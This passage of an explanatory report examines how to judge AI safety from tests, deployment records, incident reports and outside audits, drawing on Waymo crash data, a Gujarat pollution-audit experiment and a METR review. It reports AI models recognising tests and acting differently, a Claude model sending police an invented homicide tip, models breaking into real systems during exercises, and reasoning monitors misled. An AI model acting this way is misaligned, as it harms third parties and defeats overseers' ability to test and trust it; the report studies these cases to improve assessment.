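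*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they were judging, so they may share its blind spots. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, based partly on the company's alignment assessment, but acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

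### Making tests resemble real use

If a model cannot tell a test from real use, it cannot behave differently in the test. In March 2026, Anthropic described a "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell audit conversations from real ones. Anthropic used it to study the effect of giving an automated auditor resources from real deployments.

Developers can also build tests from real conversations, as OpenAI did when it had new models rewrite the last response in ChatGPT conversations. But the rest of each conversation still contains another model's writing. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages and found that the original model's identity still affected how test-like the conversation seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same model family. OpenAI's conversations came from its own older models, which should reduce the problem.

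A developer with access to a model's internals can try to directly suppress its ability to recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but the adjustment might work less well on a model that had learned to recognise tests without such deliberate training.

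Treutlein and colleagues suggest training saboteur models that recognise tests and using them as controls in future audits. If auditors searched for these models without knowing which they were, the measured catch rate would include the effect of recognition. The controls would also have to recognise tests as well as the models being audited do. A catch rate measured on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be too high for a newer model that recognises tests better.

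## What deployment records and incident reports show

An AI system may behave differently because someone is testing it. Records of real use avoid this problem, but they contain only the failures somebody noticed and wrote down. To calculate a failure rate from them, an assessor has to know how much people used the system and what share of its failures were recorded. Both figures are fairly well known for driverless cars, but outsiders usually have neither for general-purpose AI models.

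### Waymo's driving record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its website, Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The human figures come from police crash records and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates, and exclude freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely by location. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts for a federal estimate that 32% are never reported to police.

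The published rates and differences imply these counts:

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 20% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 13% |

The rule of three applies only to a record with no failures. The 3 in 3/*n* rises to 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. Waymo's three serious crashes are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 7.8 crashes over this distance, which is far below 58. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places.

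Waymo's researchers used similar methods in a peer-reviewed study of the company's first 56.7 million miles, published in 2025. They found 85% fewer serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The mileage is now nearly five times as high, and the reduction in serious crashes is 95%.

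Waymo's record is barely long enough to support a claim about deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than the average American driver. Waymo was just short of that in June, and at its recent pace would have passed it about a week later. But it counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, so up to three of them may have been fatal. With one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. The comparison with the national average is also rough, because that average includes freeways and counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts vehicles in crashes.

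The figures for single cities show how little a zero can mean. In three cities Waymo had no serious crashes at all, which its website lists as a 100% reduction in each:

| City | Miles driven | Human rate of serious crashes, per million miles | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

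The clean record in Los Angeles is good evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers. The evidence from Atlanta is weaker, because cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record there.

### Objections to the comparison

Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Quartz (2026) mentions the objection that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also says that its cities have little snow and that it cannot adjust for the time of day. These are good reasons to state the claim narrowly, but they don't give much reason to doubt it for the streets and weather it covers.

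Another objection is that "human drivers" includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly answers this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, so the record does not show that Waymo is safer than they are.

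Without the allowance for unreported human crashes, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 74% below the human rate. Waymo reports its own crashes, but it would have to be leaving out more than four in five injury crashes for its rate to match that of human drivers. Federal rules require it to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, and the regulator can investigate gaps.

Mismatched units could cause a larger error. Police statistics often count crashes, while a fleet's record counts its own vehicles that crashed. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a driverless fleet's record with the crash rate would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

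The same kind of comparison can also reduce confidence in a system. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Waymo, with about a million driverless miles, crashed less often than human drivers. Cruise, with about three-quarters of a million, crashed significantly more often than human drivers. These distances were enough for a comparison because the study counted all crashes, including minor ones.

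More than a third of Waymo's miles date from the first half of 2026, but older versions of its software drove some of the rest, so an assessor needs a reason to apply the whole record to the current version. Waymo uses a safety case, not this record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It later uses the crash figures to check that process.

### Incident lists without usage figures

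The public record for general-purpose AI consists mostly of incidents. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which is run by a non-profit organisation. Most of the reports are news stories, and editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a monitor that automatically searches the news for AI incidents. A failure usually appears in either source only if someone notices it, realises that an AI system was involved and tells a journalist who decides to cover it.

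The expected number of entries is therefore

uses × failure rate × share of failures that reach the list.

An outsider who sees only the number of entries in an incident list can't tell whether the failure rate of AI systems is rising, falling or constant, because that number also depends on how much the systems are used and what share of failures is reported. If entries double in a year while use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third, assuming the share reported stayed the same. If that share rose because journalists became more interested in AI, the failure rate has fallen further.

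Comparing companies by their number of entries is also unreliable, because a company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will have more entries than one that does neither. During a security test in May, for example, Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' websites by guessing. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a Verge report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

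Researchers can still learn something from reports without usage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars, which requires no mileage. But the mix is easy to misread. Waymo has 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than expected of human drivers. Because other types fell even more, rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected of human drivers. Someone with only the crash reports might wrongly conclude that Waymo is bad at avoiding rear-end crashes.

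### Failures that nobody reports

If a chatbot is used a million times without a reported failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in a million, assuming people report every failure. If they report only one failure in ten, the bound rises to about 3 in 100,000.

That calculation assumes that every kind of failure is equally likely to be reported. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many of the most serious failures of deployed AI look like ordinary work, so users overlook them. Some also weaken the checks that would have caught them, for example when a reviewer comes to trust a system and stops reading its answers carefully. The paper offers a framework and does not estimate how common such failures are. If users report half of all insults and one in 1,000 subtly wrong medical answers, a million uses without a report support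 an upper limit of 6 in a million for insults, but 3 in 1,000 for wrong answers.

Assessors can estimate what share of failures is reported if they also look for failures in a second way. The federal estimate for car crashes draws on insurance data and a telephone survey as well as police reports. An AI developer could have reviewers examine a random sample of conversations. If the reviewers found 40 failures and users had reported 12 of them, the reporting rate would be about 30%, provided that the reviewers were not more likely to catch the same obvious failures that users report. Outsiders cannot do this without access to the conversations.

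### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models acting in unintended ways on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. For example, models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and reached data available only for a fee. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

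In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but did not mention forms.

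The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to TechCrunch, as relayed by Bot Mutiny. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police heard about it on 7 October and called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says the police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them about it.

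A mid-September search for incidents of this kind would have found no sign of this one. The absence of reports had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people would have heard nothing whether or not a model had sent false tips. The delay does not show that there were other cases, but it makes the earlier absence of reports much less reassuring.

Delays in discovering failures also make the latest part of any record nearly worthless. If failures take 72 days to discover, the last 72 days of the record will show none, however many occurred. If use of the product also doubles every 72 days, half of all its use so far falls within that period, so the upper bound on its failure rate should be twice as high as one calculated from all its use. The usual delay may be longer than 72 days, because incidents that take longer to find are missing from the average until someone finds them.

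### Searching the logs

Anthropic had already taken longer to discover an incident. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it on. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January.

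It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than an absence of reported incidents, because the known incidents served as positive controls. But with only four controls, the 95% lower bound on the catch rate is 47%, even though the search found them all. All four were also break-ins during exercises from the same supplier, so the search may have been worse at finding other kinds of harm.

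The number of transcripts searched is known, but it doesn't give a single failure rate. The four incidents involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million of all 481 million transcripts searched. The first three involved six runs, or one in 23,500 of the original 141,000. The first rate is much lower because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone.

A third figure comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%.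 It would be misleading to apply this figure to ordinary users, or to apply the one in 69 million figure to a model hacking with its safeguards off.

### What developers have to report

American reporting rules for driverless cars cover even minor crashes, but AI developers have narrower reporting duties. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property, without undue delay.

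A false tip that a website marked as spam would probably fall under neither law. A developer cannot report a failure it has not noticed. Neither law requires developers to publish how much people use their models, so the public could not calculate a failure rate even from complete incident reports.

### After a failure

An assessor who starts from ignorance, treating all failure rates as equally likely, should expect a rate of

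(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

after *k* failures in *n* uses. The first failure in a long record therefore doubles the expected rate. If the assessor knows what caused the failure, she may have reason to change her estimate much more.

In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Cutting off the internet would fix the problem if that were the whole explanation, but by September Anthropic had concluded that the models had also misread strong evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless. It had seen milder forms of both tendencies before, but its audits before release had not warned of anything this severe. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signals about being real and that the model could solve only by breaking the rules.

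Anthropic then built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The incident had exposed a tendency that affected other models and could reappear in other tasks. The newer models took the harmful action only after writing that the test was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do in a real situation.

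The kind of failure also affects how long it takes to regain confidence. In their August 2026 paper on operational data, Salako and Muhammad consider a car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. An assessor becomes 95% confident in the monitor after about 900 billion correct decisions, and then it fails once. She needs about ten billion more correct decisions to regain her confidence if she ignores the kind of failure, but may need about ten trillion if she takes it into account.

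This is because her earlier beliefs may allow for a good monitor that almost never misses a danger and whose few failures are nearly always false alarms. Such a monitor would be very unlikely to miss a danger, so a missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor is unreliable. If she cannot rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger, then under the least favourable assumptions no number of further successes will restore her confidence. When the record contains no failures, the missing detail makes no difference.

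If the record does not show which kind of failure occurred, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating confidence for every possibility and using the lowest value. Two unclassified failures could be two false alarms, two missed dangers or one of each. Anthropic knew about the failures in its case but changed its mind about their cause, so an assessor who had relied on the July description would have had to start again.

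### What a fix restores

Removing a failure from the record after its cause has been fixed is reasonable only to the extent that there is separate evidence that the fix works and has not caused new problems. A developer who removed every failure after fixing its cause would always have a failure-free record, however often the system failed.

After the October disclosure, Anthropic said it had built tools that blocked all the cases it described. This shows the tools work on known cases, but similar ones may get past them. Anthropic had also tested several safeguards on the break-ins. Its new live monitors caught them reliably, and the safeguards built into one of its coding products would have stopped two of the three main incidents. A set of monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the systems as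 simulated.

Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. This seems sensible, since a model without internet access cannot send a false tip to a website. But for the same reason, a lack of such incidents while access is off won't be evidence that the models have become less inclined to cause them.

### Near misses

Near misses are more common than serious failures, so they seem a promising way to learn about rare harm. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a search of recent tests for models that had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them away from other systems. The search found no model that had broken out of a sandbox built with Anthropic's own tools. It did find setup mistakes that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. Finding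 these mistakes gave Anthropic a chance to fix them before anyone was harmed.

Counting near misses does not by itself lower the bound on serious failures. Suppose a model carries out two million tasks and escapes from its sandbox in 200 of them, without causing harm. By the rule of three, at most 1.5% of escapes cause harm. Since one task in 10,000 involves an escape, the rate of harm is at most 1.5 in a million tasks. Applying the rule directly to the two million harmless tasks gives the same bound.

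Near misses improve the estimate when assessors can find out how likely they were to end badly. A developer could replay each of the 200 escapes many times in a sealed copy of the environment. Anthropic did something similar with a research model that had stopped attacking a system once it identified the system as real. When researchers reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. The good outcome may therefore have been luck, and such outcomes can be a warning even though people often find them reassuring.

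Waymo has used simulation in the same way. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators who could take control, and includes collisions that happened only in simulation.

Minor collisions can also be used to estimate how many serious ones to expect, but this requires knowing the ratio between the two, which can differ between systems. In the human figures that Waymo uses, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. At that ratio, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. The estimate was too high for Waymo, but it would be too low for a system that rarely has minor crashes and handles emergencies badly.

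## What outside audits add

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems. They choose the tests, keep the logs and decide what to publish, so outsiders have to take much of what developers say on trust. In an audit, an outside party examines a developer's systems, evidence or procedures against stated criteria. This can give outsiders a reason to believe a developer's claim, but how strong a reason depends on what the auditor examined and how reliable the auditor is.

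### What an auditor examines

An auditor who tests a system directly produces new evidence about it. Suppose an auditor tests a developer's model with a method that finds nine in ten serious faults. If the auditor found none, that would be good evidence that the model has no serious faults, even if the developer's own tests were weak.

An auditor can also check the developer's evidence. She might regrade a sample of the answers from Anna's test and ask how Anna measured the test's catch rate. If she finds no problems, outsiders have better grounds for accepting Anna's likelihood ratio of 0.10, but the audit does not lower the ratio.

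An auditor who checks only procedures can confirm that a developer followed its own rules. If Ben's rules call for 300 ordinary prompts before release, an auditor can truthfully certify that he ran all 300, but the evidence that his model is safe is as weak as before. A narrow scope can cause a similar problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

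Even a correct finding can mislead people about the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor may correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled, while the company's own staff use a riskier model that nobody audited. Or the company may relax a filter or give the chatbot a new tool the week after the audit. The auditor therefore has to state which version and settings the finding covers, and when it stops applying.

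### The auditor as a witness

An unsafe system gets a bad report only if the auditor has access to the place where the fault would show, recognises the fault and reports it. Suppose the chances of these steps are 80%, 60% and 75%, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. An unsafe system then has a 36% chance of a bad report. If safe systems always get good reports, an unsafe system is 0.64 times as likely as a safe one to get a good report, which is the report's likelihood ratio. An auditor with the same access and skill who always reported the faults she found would lower that ratio only to 0.52.

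The developer's choice of auditor matters too. Suppose an auditor has a 60% chance of giving an unsafe system a bad report, so a good report has a likelihood ratio of 0.40. A developer with an unsafe system could hire three such auditors and publish only the most favourable report. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gives a good report is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A reader who knew about this practice should therefore give the published report a likelihood ratio of 0.78. If the developer had to publish all three reports and all were good, the ratio would be about 0.06.

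### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how much auditors' honesty depends on who chooses, pays and checks them. They studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where those likely to pollute heavily had been required since 1996 to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

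The system already had rules to protect auditors' independence. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could take away the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

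The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. In the reformed system, they assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

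Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. If the repeated readings are correct, the published estimates imply these figures:

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings really within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that an auditor reported a violation as within the limit | 65% | 14% |
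| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really a violation | 34% | 8% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of all readings to 5%. A report of compliance had a likelihood ratio of about 0.65 under the usual system and 0.14 under the reformed one. These ratios assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, their reports of compliance were weaker evidence than this.

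The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors under the usual system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% above the limit. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors. The plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

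Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the payments helped. The researchers also argue that the parts support each other. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. They caution that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors. Gujarat changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her colleagues belong.

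### What carries over to AI

Outside evaluators of AI face the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors. Brundage and colleagues report that these evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and that developers can strongly influence what they examine and publish. The Gujarat auditors filed false reports despite rotation rules and the threat of losing their licences, so similar rules for AI auditors may not be enough if developers still choose and pay them.

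AI audits are harder to recheck than pollution audits. Two laboratories can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare their results, but nobody has a reliable way to detect hidden aims in a model. A second team could still regrade transcripts or rerun some of the first team's tests. An accrediting body could also give auditors models with planted faults, without warning, to check whether they find them.

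Gujarat's auditors also knew how to measure pollution and only had to report it truthfully. An AI auditor may be honest and still miss the fault, as auditors often did in the experiment with sabotaged research projects. In that case, better incentives would make reports more truthful but not much better as evidence of safety.

Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Dozens of firms audited the plants in Gujarat, but few people are qualified to audit the few leading AI developers. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in complex settings, which seems a sensible compromise for AI.

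### METR's review of a sabotage risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models and relies on developers for access to them, examined the report's argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

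METR saw the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and a draft of an internal Anthropic review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR drew on its own measurements of the model's abilities, but it had not made them specially for the review. The review was therefore mainly a check of the developer's evidence. METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but gave mixed ratings to the four main claims behind it:

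| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

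The third claim is about how reliably the assessment catches problems. METR accepted that Anthropic had found no dangerous goals, but was unsure whether it would have found them if they were there. Its main worry was that Opus 4.6 could recognise artificial test scenarios. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it might have missed more.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic had relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. If Anthropic followed up only with those five, the number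 of worrying answers could fall but not rise.

METR's review improved some of the evidence. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the withdrawn objections was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, when they could also arise earlier. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage covertly, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

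METR had to take some of Anthropic's answers on trust. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for anything that rewarded a model for seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic said its staff had looked at those environments and found them no more worrying than the rest. This reassured METR, though the review does not describe METR inspecting the environments itself. METR had also not yet tested whether Opus 4.6 could evade monitoring without writing out its reasoning, which the previous model sometimes seemed able to do.

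METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable, but a few weeks is a short time. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip its model sent to the Philadelphia police, so METR might have finished before anyone discovered a similar failure.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review. A reviewer facing a veto might soften criticism to get the review published, though a favourable review would still have some value. METR could say publicly that it was conducting a review, so people would have noticed if none appeared. It rephrased one minor point at Anthropic's request and said this did not affect its main conclusions. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

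In its review, METR judged only that Anthropic's evidence, as METR understood it, was good enough to support the conclusion "very low but not negligible". Neither organisation gave a number for "very low", so it is hard to say what later evidence would prove them wrong.

METR first reviewed such a report in October 2025, and in May 2026 it examined another of Anthropic's arguments, about models that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again criticised the use of survey evidence. It covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Outside review has not become routine either. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, could have asked for a review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

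### Levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell a quick check from a thorough investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can do | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test one system from outside and see some internal information about it | Yes |
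| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Repeat some of the developer's tests, remove safeguards, read internal safety documents and interview staff | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine the inside of every model and pursue any concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verify enough to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive | No |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At either level, an auditor may find honest mistakes but is less likely to uncover deliberate deception. The paper describes METR's 2025 review as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Many of the paper's contributors have an interest in the growth of auditing, since three work at METR and others work for organisations that test or insure AI systems.

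The levels make it easier to compare how much work auditors did, but they mostly describe effort and access. Two auditors could both meet the requirements for AAL-2 but differ greatly in how many faults they would find. An assessor would still need a catch rate to turn either audit into a likelihood ratio.

### Commitments and laws in December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that includes outside audits. The commitments are voluntary. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes them as part of a policy of self-regulation.

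On 3 December, the White House published deadlines for each company to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Minimum internal standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may arrive before the standards exist. If each company writes its own standards, an auditor who checks only compliance can confirm that the company followed them, but not that they are good enough.

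Some states have passed laws related to outside audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes 2026 measures in Illinois, California and Virginia. The coalition is an advocacy group whose staff advised lawmakers in Illinois and testified in California.

Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. California is creating a register of AI auditors and will allow only those on it to offer or conduct AI audits. A second California law directs a state agency to gather experts and others to develop standards for auditors. Virginia has only told a state commission to study how to license auditors, so its legislature may consider a licensing bill in 2027.

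### Who pays, who accredits and whether auditors can keep up

Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. The danger is obvious in AI, where there are so few leading developers to audit. The paper calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for research into other ways of paying them. A central fund like Gujarat's would address the problem more directly, as long as the developers paying into it could not choose their auditors.

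There is also no agreed standard for who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's safety controls and then give them a favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter requirements, but the accord does lack these definitions.

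Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit body oversee AI auditors, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. They doubt that governments could do most audits themselves, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models. Whoever accredits auditors, a licence would be better evidence of skill if applicants had to find planted faults to earn it.

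In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. The evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko reports several objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warns that evaluators would make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them.

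Better access could therefore make auditors less frank. If working inside the company raised the earlier auditor's chance of getting the access she needs from 80% to 95%, but lowered her chance of reporting a fault from 75% to 60%, the chance of an unfavorable report on an unsafe system would fall slightly, from 36% to 34%. Rotating the evaluators or having a second team recheck some of their work might preserve the benefit of access. Chiodo adds that auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents may help them no more than none would.

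Auditors' methods may also become less effective as models improve. The non-profit laboratory Transluce, which studies and tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that advanced models behave differently depending on who they think the user is. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought they were talking to an AI company's employee. According to Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, older models sometimes mentioned this in their written reasoning, but newer ones do not.

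Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both such samples and deliberate tests.

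## Accident inquiries and studies of assessors

On 2 September 2006 a British Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had written a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, the Ministry of Defence had accepted it and an independent adviser had signed it off. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an official inquiry into what had gone wrong and reported its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

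### How the Nimrod safety case was made

The safety case took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and a project team at the ministry carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser.

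BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire around a hot-air duct near the fuel tanks, was in both groups, and this was the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. At meetings in 2004 BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed them off without reading any of them. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

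Many of the statements in the safety case were also false. A British military manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, lists several that concern the fire:

| According to the safety case | On the real aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment in the bay would detect and put out a fire | The bay had no such equipment |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it in flight to supply extra air conditioning |
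| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
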